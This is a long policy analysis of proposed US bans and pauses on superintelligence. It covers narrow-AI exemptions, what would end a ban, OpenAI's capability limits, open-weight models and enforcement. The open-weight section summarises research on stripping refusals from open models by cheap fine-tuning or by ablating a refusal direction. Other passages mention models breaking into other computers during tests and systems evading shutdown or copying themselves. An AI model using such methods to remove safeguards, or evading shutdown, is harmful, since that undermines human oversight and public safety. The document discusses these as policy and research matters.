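Supporters answer that narrow tools are exempt. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reported. This answer is convincing for a tool like AlphaFold, because its developers could retrain it hundreds of times without bringing any one model near the threshold.

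The argument is less convincing for general models, which scientists also use. The mathematician who announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had worked with Claude, a general model that can also write poems and plan holidays. A hospital might fine-tune the largest Llama 3.1 to summarise patients' records. Although this use is narrow, the pause would forbid it for the same reason it would forbid the large companion chatbot. The hospital could use the smaller version instead, perhaps with slightly worse results.

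So the objection is partly right. Scientists could go on using every model that was already public, but would have to do without the better ones that companies would otherwise have released. Most scientists would barely notice a six-month pause, but if it lasted ten years, some patients might die who could have lived. Supporters can reasonably say that this is worth it to avoid a catastrophe, but then they are admitting that the pause would hold back medicine.

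Lowering the threshold as methods improved would make that problem worse. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations. That is well below 10^25, but three years of cuts at the rate implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate would put ESM3 above the threshold. The secretary would then need a separate exemption for biology, one of the fields where an exemption could be dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, set a stricter rule for biology than for general models. Developers had to report general models above 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23.

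Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggests a better way to spare narrow AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can safely have a great deal of AI that lacks at least one of the three. He also proposes limiting training to 10^27 operations, a hundred times the Ban Act's threshold. Rules like these would leave medical research almost untouched for now. They would also leave the Teamsters' driverless truck on the road because the truck, though autonomous and good at driving, can't do anything else.

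## What would have to be true before a ban could end

Members of the coalition have endorsed different positions on whether a ban on superintelligence could ever end. The Statement sets two conditions for lifting it, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but meeting them would not automatically end the ban. Under the Declaration, the ban would last only "until" those conditions are met. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently but only pause work on other advanced AI.

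*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is stricter than the word "until" suggests, because its other principles have no end date. They rule out systems that can improve themselves autonomously, "enfeeble" their users or supplant family and friends. A company could satisfy both the scientists and the public and still break one of these rules. For example, even a safe superintelligence might enfeeble people if they came to consult it before every decision.

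Neither text covers what happens if scientists find a flaw a year after the ban ends, or if the public comes to regret its approval. By then it could be too late to restore the ban.

### The permanent ban and the temporary pause

Sanders said his bill would "permanently ban" the development of superintelligence, according to the release in the Orlando Advocate, and the summary by Sanders and Casar gives no condition for ending the ban. Because no Congress can bind a later one, "permanent" means only that the ban has no expiry date. As Landes points out, Congress could reverse it by passing another law.

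Whether a ban is permanent or conditional partly determines which side has to pass a new law. Under the Ban Act, the companies would need one to end the ban. If a ban on superintelligence instead ended automatically once an official certified that the conditions held, its supporters would need a new law to keep it. Supporters of the federal assault weapons ban, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, needed such a law in 2004, and the ban lapsed because Congress did not pass one.

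However, Congress could repeal a permanent ban without either of the Statement's conditions being met, even while most scientists still thought superintelligence was dangerous. The national prohibition of alcohol was part of the US Constitution, and it still lasted less than 14 years.

Some supporters of the bill give reasons that fit a conditional ban better. Narativ reported that Casar wants to avoid "machines that go beyond humans' ability to shut them down". If somebody proved that a superintelligence would always shut down on command, this reason would no longer apply, but the bill would still ban the system. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which doesn't commit him to a permanent one. A defender of the permanent ban could reply that Congress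 should examine any proof of reliable shutdown itself and not leave the decision to an agency.

The pause on advanced AI has a more definite end. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so Congress would need to define "fully staffed" if it wanted the pause to end.

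Sanders has attached broader conditions to another bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) reports that this law would have to cover jobs, labour standards, utility costs and pollution as well as safety. Unions could ask for similar conditions in the Ban Act, but each one could prolong the pause after the scientists were satisfied.

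### What would count as scientific consensus

AI researchers were far from a consensus when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

Even if opinion shifted, somebody would have to decide whose opinion counted. Imagine 1,000 specialists, of whom 600 work for AI companies. If 90% of the company researchers and half of the independent ones think a design is safe, 740 of the 1,000 agree, even though the independent scientists, who have the least to gain, are evenly split. Excluding the company researchers would remove their bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the systems best.

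Scientists could also agree about the risk and disagree about whether it was acceptable. If they all put the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 1%, that would mean an expected 80 million deaths in a population of eight billion. By comparison, American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per reactor in 10,000 years, and most such accidents would kill few people or nobody. How much risk to accept is a political decision, and scientists have no special authority to make it.

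A consensus that one design is safe would not show that others are. The Statement and the Declaration both describe a single prohibition, so if one careful laboratory proved its design safe, the ban could end for careless laboratories too. A well-drafted law would exempt the proven design and keep the ban on everything else. Yoshua Bengio's proposal would do this by requiring developers to prove each system safe to independent experts before training it.

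The proof would have to come before anybody built the system, so scientists would have to rely on theory and tests of weaker systems. Anyone who thinks such evidence can never be good enough in effect supports a permanent ban.

Neither text names a body to certify the consensus. The companies have offered to judge their own safety. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in a release that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. OpenAI's pause later that month is a partial counterexample, though OpenAI decided when to begin it. Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to do the testing. Their bill, according to the text on congress.wiki, is meant to give Congress test results on which to base regulation. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on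 AI, but its mandate is to summarise evidence, not to prescribe policy.

An independent panel that published its estimate of the risk, with any dissents, would probably be the best judge of the science. Elected politicians could then decide whether that risk was low enough to end the ban, and voters would know who was responsible for the decision.

### Whose approval counts

An opinion poll would be the cheapest way to measure public buy-in and probably the worst. The Declaration's poll had a sample of 1,004 likely voters, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a result of 52% could come from a public that was slightly opposed. Most people would also be answering about a technology they had never seen, after heavy advertising by companies with a fortune at stake.

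A referendum would at least be official. In 1978 Austria held one on whether to start up a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf. Just over half the voters said no, and the station has never operated. Austria could leave the reactor switched off, but a vote on superintelligence might come too late if the developer had already finished the system.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of ordinary residents whether halted genetic research should resume. In 1974 biologists had paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At a conference in California the next year, they agreed to resume under safety rules. Cambridge's council wasn't satisfied with that agreement, and in 1976 it halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel questioned scientists for several months and recommended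 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Its recommendation gave a better idea of what informed people would accept than a poll would have, although the panel was small and the city manager had chosen its members.

Cambridge's residents could reasonably decide for themselves because they lived closest to the laboratories, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if 70% of them approved, that would be less than 3% of the people affected. If the risk to others is a reason for a ban, as the extinction argument holds, one country's voters can't consent on everyone's behalf.

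The alternatives also have problems. If every government had a veto, a single small state could keep the ban in place forever, or sell its vote. A worldwide referendum would have to include countries that don't hold free elections. A treaty in which governments speak for their citizens seems the most practical option, though people living under dictatorships would have consented in name only.

### If a superintelligence were proven safe

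Suppose an American company convinces nearly every scientist that it can build and control a superintelligence, and 65% of voters in a fair worldwide referendum approve. The company would own the system. The Declaration's conditions would be met, and the Statement would no longer prevent anyone from lifting the ban.

| Motive | What members have said | What the argument implies |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Stuart Russell asks for adequate safety measures; Bengio wants to "safely advance" | Accept |
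| Human dignity | Johnnie Moore calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary"; Walter Kim opposes a race without moral parameters | Refuse, if replacing people is wrong in itself; otherwise it depends who has the power |
| Self-government | Sanders wants half the companies' stock in public hands; Bannon refuses AI executives "carte blanche" | Accept if ownership changes |
| Jobs | The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wants the benefits "widely shared" and no displacement of workers | Accept if people have a secure income, unless work matters for its own sake |
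| Harm to children | Mathias Habib's father welcomes AI that helps cure cancer but not AI that talks to children | Accept with limits on children's use |

The middle column gives only these people's closest public views, because none of them was answering this hypothetical question. Some members would reject the question. Stephen Fry, for example, thinks a superintelligence is by definition uncontrollable, so he would presumably suspect a mistake in the proof.

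The scientists' approval might be less complete than the table suggests. A perfectly controllable system would obey an owner who wanted to rule the world, so someone who fears that humanity will lose power over its own future still has reason to ask who controls the system.

The referendum would address Sanders's complaint that nobody had asked the public, but a few rich people would still own the most powerful technology in history. His wealth fund would address that by taking half of the company's stock. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that critics warn the plan would drive AI companies abroad. If the critics are right, Congress should settle the ownership before the ban ends, because afterwards the company could take the system abroad. Bannon might be content with firm control by the American government, but the 96% of people who aren't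 American might not be.

A union could accept the system in return for a guaranteed income, but workers who had lost their bargaining power would depend on the government to keep paying it. In its supplement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute also asks for technology that "does not lead to the displacement of workers". Read literally, this would rule out almost any business use of a superintelligence, since a company would buy one largely to do work that people do now.

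The proof would reassure parents who distrust the companies, at least if it covered harm to users as well as loss of control. It would not address the argument that children need other people, but that argument is a reason to restrict children's access to the system rather than to prevent anyone from building it.

The replacement argument is the clearest reason to keep a ban in place. According to this argument, having a machine take over people's roles wrongs them, even if the machine is safe and 65% of them vote for it. Some who hold this view might allow a superintelligence to work only on physics or medicine. Others would want a permanent ban.

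In practice, the ban might have many more defenders than the arguments imply. A union or an opponent of monopoly who could accept superintelligence on the right terms would still have good reason to support the ban until those terms were law, because the company would have much less need to bargain once the system existed.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI doubt that proof of good behaviour would be enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they write that even with "perfectly aligned AI, something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is plausible. If a government had an adviser that was always right for reasons no minister could follow, the ministers would be free to reject its advice but would have no basis for doing so, and they would soon approve whatever it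 recommended.

Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would set a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

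OpenAI's position is both looser and stricter than a ban until safety is shown. It is looser because the Statement would stop the development of superintelligence now, while OpenAI would carry on and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It is stricter because OpenAI would still limit how far a system could exceed people, even once the Statement's two conditions held and the Statement would allow a system of any power.

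OpenAI's position has changed since 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said that stopping the development of human-level AI forever was neither possible nor desirable. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international inspectorate and perhaps an agreed cap on how fast AI could improve each year. Das reported that in November 2025 the company objected only to deploying a superintelligence that nobody could control. By September 2026, Altman was telling the UN Security Council that developers shouldn't even train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The company now says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. This is consistent with what it said in 2023, because it still expects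 to find a way to build superintelligence that keeps people in control.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gave the *n* tokens that actually came next probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

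Perplexity is poorly suited to setting a limit "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at this task than even quite small models of the time, which were not superintelligent. Perplexity can rank one model against another, but it doesn't show how far either exceeds a human scientist. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

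Diario TI also notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The proposal relies on standards the companies agree among themselves. Dario Amodei, whose own proposal came out a few hours earlier, wants public agencies or licensed testers to have legal power to block training. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman left it to society to choose how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but didn't explain how society would choose. As it stands, the proposal leaves most decisions to the companies, so a coalition member who distrusts them has little reason to accept it in place of a ban.

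### Whether to leave the ending vague

The Statement's vagueness about how the ban would end probably helped it attract signers. Russell can sign because he expects the ban to end when somebody solves the safety problem, and Moore can sign without agreeing that it should ever end. Including an automatic end might have lost Moore's signature, while making the ban permanent would probably have lost Russell's and Bengio's. The vagueness also has a scientific reason, since tests written in 2025 might be useless for a system designed in 2035.

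The coalition would weaken when a laboratory, at a time of its own choosing, announced that it had met the test for ending the ban. The announcement would convince some scientists but not others. Those it convinced would have no further reason to support a ban, so the coalition would lose some of its most authoritative members just when companies were pressing hardest for permission to build superintelligence. People who had always wanted a permanent ban, as some of the public do, would accuse those scientists of betrayal.

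Scientists have tried a similar pair of conditions before. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes to human embryos in the clinic "unless and until" the safety issues were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus". They gave nobody the authority to decide when these conditions had been met. Fourteen months later a committee of the US National Academies set out criteria under which trials might go ahead, and broad societal consensus wasn't among them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Most scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

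The coalition could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing now on who will judge, even if it can't agree on what would convince the judges. Russell and Moore can choose how a scientific panel is appointed, or which countries must consent, without settling whether a safe superintelligence would be good. Those choices would be much harder after a laboratory had made its claim, because each man would know which choice favoured his side.

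## Whether open-weight models should be allowed

If a panel of scientists found a model unsafe, the government could order its developer to switch it off. But if the developer had already published the weights, thousands of other people might have copies that the order wouldn't reach. People who fear losing control of AI therefore see publication as weakening any halt, while many who fear monopoly see it as one of the few things that stops a handful of companies from owning the technology.

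The dispute over open weights is about the less capable models that would still be legal under a ban on superintelligence, because if the ban worked, there would be no superintelligence to publish.

### Why publication could defeat a halt

The argument against publishing runs as follows.

1. A halt works only if somebody can stop further work on a dangerous system, including one whose dangers come to light late.
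2. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone with suitable computers can remove a model's safeguards or train it further.
3. Some models well short of superintelligence would be dangerous without safeguards, or would give a rule-breaker most of what they needed to build something stronger.
4. Therefore developers must not publish the weights of those models.

Researchers have shown how easily people can remove safeguards from open-weight models. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor, and afterwards the model refused only about 1% of such requests on two standard tests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes a method that needs no fine-tuning.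 A model represents each request as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In all 13 open models they studied, one direction in that space largely determined whether the model refused. When they edited the weights to remove that direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests, and their other abilities hardly changed.

Developers can make tampering harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, though they could use the material when it was in the prompt. Filtering suits a narrow subject like this one. Planning and programming skills, which worry people who fear loss of control, would be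 much harder to filter out, and customers want them.

The third premise is less certain, but DeepSeek's reported costs suggest how much a published model can save the next developer. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. It later reported spending about $294,000 on the extra training that turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In an early version of R1, this kind of training raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. Because DeepSeek had published V3's weights, another skilled team could have tried the same thing without paying to train V3.

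Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm that publication adds to what people can already do with search engines and closed models, and that most studies hadn't measured it. This is a fair objection to loose claims about bioweapons. It is weaker against the worry that open weights would undermine a halt, because outsiders could keep training an open model after the government ordered everyone to stop, which they couldn't do with a closed one.

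Publishing weights also helps scientists learn how to control AI. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to find the direction behind refusals, and researchers outside the big companies can rarely look inside a closed model. A complete ban on publishing weights would slow some of the research that the Statement's first condition depends on.

Geoffrey Hinton has compared publishing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons at RadioShack, an American electronics chain. Yoshua Bengio's view is more qualified. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which he chaired, acknowledged that open weights help research and innovation but warned that nobody can withdraw every copy if a serious flaw turns up.

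### Why opponents of monopoly want publication

The argument on the other side also has a simple form.

1. A few companies should not control a technology that everyone else depends on.
2. People who can run and alter a model themselves depend much less on the company that made it.
3. Publishing the weights lets them do so.
4. Therefore the law should let developers publish.

The second premise is plausible for most customers. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can raise the price, change the model or refuse a customer. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the version it has tested and doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for people to have power over their personal data, which is another reason to favour models that people can run on their own machines.

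Some critics of concentrated power doubt that publishing model weights does much to spread that power. One is Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, a messaging service that publishes its own code. *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024), which she wrote with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, argues that even the most open model leaves the computing power, much of the data and the main programming tools with a few large companies. Those companies can also gain from openness, because outsiders improve their products for free and get used to their tools. The paper argues that openness cannot replace antitrust law and other limits on the companies, but it does not call for a ban on publication.

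Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons to help people share their work freely, went further in *The Economist* in 2024, arguing that the most capable models should not be freely available. That summer he joined Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell in supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models. Although he has long advocated openness, he evidently accepts an exception for systems that might cause a catastrophe.

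The argument that open-weight models act as a check on the large companies also relies on somebody with a great deal of money choosing to publish the weights. The check is weak when that publisher is itself a large company, because it can stop publishing. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open-source AI was good for Meta because it kept the company from depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later, in an essay on superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

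Rules on publication could also hurt small developers most, since they have the least money for lawyers and tests. Ball, who opposes a ban, has drafted a federal statute with a finding that inconsistent state rules impede competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". Others, including the columnist in Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, fear the power that the Ban Act would give the federal government. The column isn't about open weights, but a federal department could not easily take away a model that its opponents already hold.

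### How far open models are behind

How much open models could endanger a halt or restrain a monopoly depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its index of general capability to estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had compared results on individual tests and found lags of between five and 22 months. The methods differ, so the gap may have shrunk by less than the difference between these figures. Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

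A short lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones strengthens the arguments both for and against allowing open weights. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological or chemical weapons. If open models were then between three months and a year behind, open models of similar general ability, with safeguards that anyone could remove, arrived between August 2025 and May 2026. The average lag may not hold for biology. But one company's safeguards do little for the world's safety if an equivalent model without them appears within a year. The same short lag helps businesses that want an alternative to the leading companies.

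Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. By late 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen series and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were among the leaders. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. An American ban on publishing open models would not affect copies people already have, and it could leave American companies that want an open model choosing mainly among Chinese ones.

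### What the other camps have said

Advocates of national sovereignty can find reasons to support or oppose open-weight models. Steve Bannon has no well-known position on them, but Josh Hawley has a clearer record. In June 2023, after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, he and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain that Meta had released it with too little protection against misuse. In January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, which critics said could make it a crime to download DeepSeek. The Trump administration took nearly the opposite view in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to publish their models so that the rest of the world would build on American technology.

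For a country without a leading AI company, an open model may be the only capable one that a foreign government or company can't switch off. But open models also help rivals. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute doesn't mention open weights in the supplement it attached to the Declaration, but two of the policies it lists there could conflict on this question. The Institute wants transparency about how AI works, and publishing a model's weights can help with that. It also wants to protect intellectual property, which publishing weights can make harder because a developer can't remove a writer's work from copies that other people have downloaded. The Institute doesn't indicate which policy matters more.

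Parents' groups in the coalition have no well-known common position either. Megan Garcia and Mathias Habib's parents made their demands of companies that run chatbots, which can add an age check or close an account. If a teenager runs an open model on a home computer, no company can do either.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, reported finding more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make such images offline without being detected. The image generators involved were small enough to run at home, so a rule aimed at the most powerful models would not restrict them.

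### How legal texts treat publication

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, explicitly covers open-source releases. According to the text in AGORA, it defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A developer that did this without joining the government's testing programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

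The bill would not stop every dangerous release, however. It makes developers take part in testing and hand over whatever the Energy Department asks for, which can include the weights, but it doesn't require a model to pass. A company could cooperate, receive an alarming report and still legally publish the weights. The bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer, so a start-up that downloaded a model above the bill's threshold and retrained it would have to join the testing programme too.

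The Ban Act would restrict open-weight models, although its sponsors don't mention them in the release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would outlaw developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, and that companies would need authorisation to distribute the advanced models that the pause covers. Publishing weights is a way of distributing a model, and downloading them is a way of acquiring it. The criminal penalties would apply to some company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals" who break the law recklessly, which could include a hobbyist working alone.

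In their first summary, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman abilities. S. 2938 uses almost the same words, but the sponsors' later release omits the phrase. This wording would matter a great deal for open models because anyone can modify them, perhaps with a technique invented after they were published, while a closed model's developer can limit who modifies it and how. A court would need to decide whether "easily" means easily for a leading laboratory or for a student with one graphics card.

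Tom's Guide reports that the new department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. This is practical for a model that runs in one company's data centres, but if the weights have been published, officials would have to find every copy, and many would be abroad.

California's legislators faced this problem with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, and defenders of open weights pointed out that nobody who had published a model could do that. The bill's author then limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. This change would have let developers publish their models, but it also exempted the copies that would be hardest to shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

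The Declaration has a similar weakness. Its off-switch clause requires "human operators" to be able to shut down a powerful system. Someone who runs a downloaded model is its operator and can turn off the computer, so an open model might satisfy the clause even though nobody could stop all the copies. The clause would need different wording to rule out publishing a model's weights.

### Free publication below a threshold

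The simplest compromise lets developers publish any model trained with less than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, which excuses open models from some paperwork, but generally not if training them took more than 10^25 operations.

At that level, the compromise would currently give opponents of monopoly much of what they want. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a third of the threshold. If the Ban Act's pause stopped everyone from training larger models, open developers would also have time to catch up with the leaders.

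People who fear loss of control worry that a fixed compute threshold would let developers publish increasingly capable models. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 halvings). Matching a model that needed 10^26 operations when the law passed would then take only 10^25, and developers could publish the new model freely. Congress could lower the threshold, but that would not affect models already published.

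Testing the worst that outsiders could do with a model would improve the compromise. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's "high" risk level and added little to what other open models could do. A regulator could require such a test, preferably run by someone other than the developer. The result would still be only a lower bound on the danger, because an outsider might later find a better method.

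### Delayed publication

Developers could instead keep a model closed for a fixed period and publish it if nothing alarming happened. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published the smallest version in February and the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

A delay gives other people time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If a new closed model can find weaknesses in banking software, banks can use it to fix them before an open model with the same ability arrives. This works well for software, which engineers can fix in days, but badly for pandemics, because a new vaccine takes months and protects only people who receive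 it.

Waiting a year before releasing a model's weights does less to prevent loss of control. A year of harmless use shows that the model is safe when its developer runs it with safeguards in place, but not what it could become after another team trains it further. A compulsory delay would also set back opponents of monopoly, because it would keep open competitors at least a year behind any company still allowed to improve its closed models.

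### Publicly owned models

A third proposal is for governments to build models themselves, as Switzerland has done. In September 2025, two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, along with its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so it too is below 10^25. Apertus was less capable than the best commercial models, but it gives schools and small companies an alternative that no business controls. It also addresses much of Whittaker's complaint that "open" models usually come from large companies that keep the data secret.

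Publishing a model's weights is as risky when a government owns the model as when Meta does, because a stranger can strip out the safeguards just as easily. A public laboratory could keep its most capable models closed, as Bengio's idea of a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories for defensive research would allow. That might reassure the scientists, but a public body would then control access to the models instead of a company. The stock fund proposed by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders would not guarantee wider access either, since the companies could keep their models closed.

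A law could narrow the disagreement by requiring the owner of a powerful closed model, public or private, to sell access to everyone on the same terms. Regulators have often treated railways and telephone networks this way. Small companies could then build on the best model without fearing that its owner would favour its own products. They still could not inspect the model fully, alter it as they liked or keep using it after the owner withdrew it, so people who value independence as well as fair prices would object.

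Where the two arguments conflict, the case for caution is stronger, because wrongly forbidding publication is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. A government can let the developer publish later. A few companies may grow too powerful in the meantime, but courts have broken up monopolies before. No court can retrieve a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. This is a good reason to withhold models close to the limit of what a ban allows, but a poor reason to restrict a model like Apertus.

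## Who would enforce a ban, at home and against China

A ban on superintelligence needs someone to detect and stop violations. A federal agency could do this inside the United States, but it would have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Members of the coalition disagree about how the American government should act, and much more about what to do about China.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

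The Ban Act would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with an advisory board of AI experts. Sanders and Casar say the department would monitor the most capable systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", so monitoring would begin long before a company had a product to sell. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders's office justified the bill partly by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

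The department would supervise the removal of any dangerous ability it found, such as getting round a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying an AI system means deleting the weights and every backup, and officials would have trouble confirming that no copy was left. If the extinction argument is right, they might also act too late, since a system able to overthrow a government could presumably copy itself elsewhere first. The department's most valuable power would therefore be to refuse permission before training starts. Tom's Guide reports that companies would need authorisation to develop an advanced model as well as to distribute one.

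The sponsors compare the maximum sentence, 20 years in prison, with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties cover people who act recklessly, which in American law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An executive who read a colleague's warning and went ahead with a training run might therefore be liable, while an engineer who honestly failed to foresee what the run would produce should not be. This gives executives a reason to listen to warnings but also to discourage staff from writing them down, so the department would need to protect whistleblowers.

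Under the "corporate death penalty", the government would dissolve a company and permanently cancel its charter. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide. If it couldn't seize them, the staff could take the model to a new company and continue their work.

A government probably wouldn't dissolve a very large company. In 2002 a criminal conviction finished off the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when little of the firm remained, and prosecutors have since often settled with big companies to avoid a similar result. Hospitals and government departments rely on Google's and Microsoft's software, so closing either company would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. The threat of dissolution is therefore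 most believable against a start-up, which is less likely to build superintelligence. Prison sentences for executives avoid this problem because the company can stay open.

The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times noted. Even if it passed, the president would choose the new secretary, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint someone who agrees.

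### Sanders and Bannon at the Assembly

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, NPR reported. Sanders announced his bill and called for "binding international safety rules" (Scripps News). He hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met at the White House the following week.

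Bannon wanted to deal with China first and American companies afterwards. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that he told the audience the United States should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party. China would get no American chips or technology, and Chinese nationals would have to leave American laboratories. "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," he said, according to Scripps News.

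A president can do much of what Bannon wants under existing laws, which let him restrict exports and revoke visas. Sanders needs Congress, because only Congress can create a new crime or a cabinet department, and a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Executive action is much quicker, but the next president can undo it, as Trump undid Biden's order on AI. Trump's own measures have been mild so far. An order he signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

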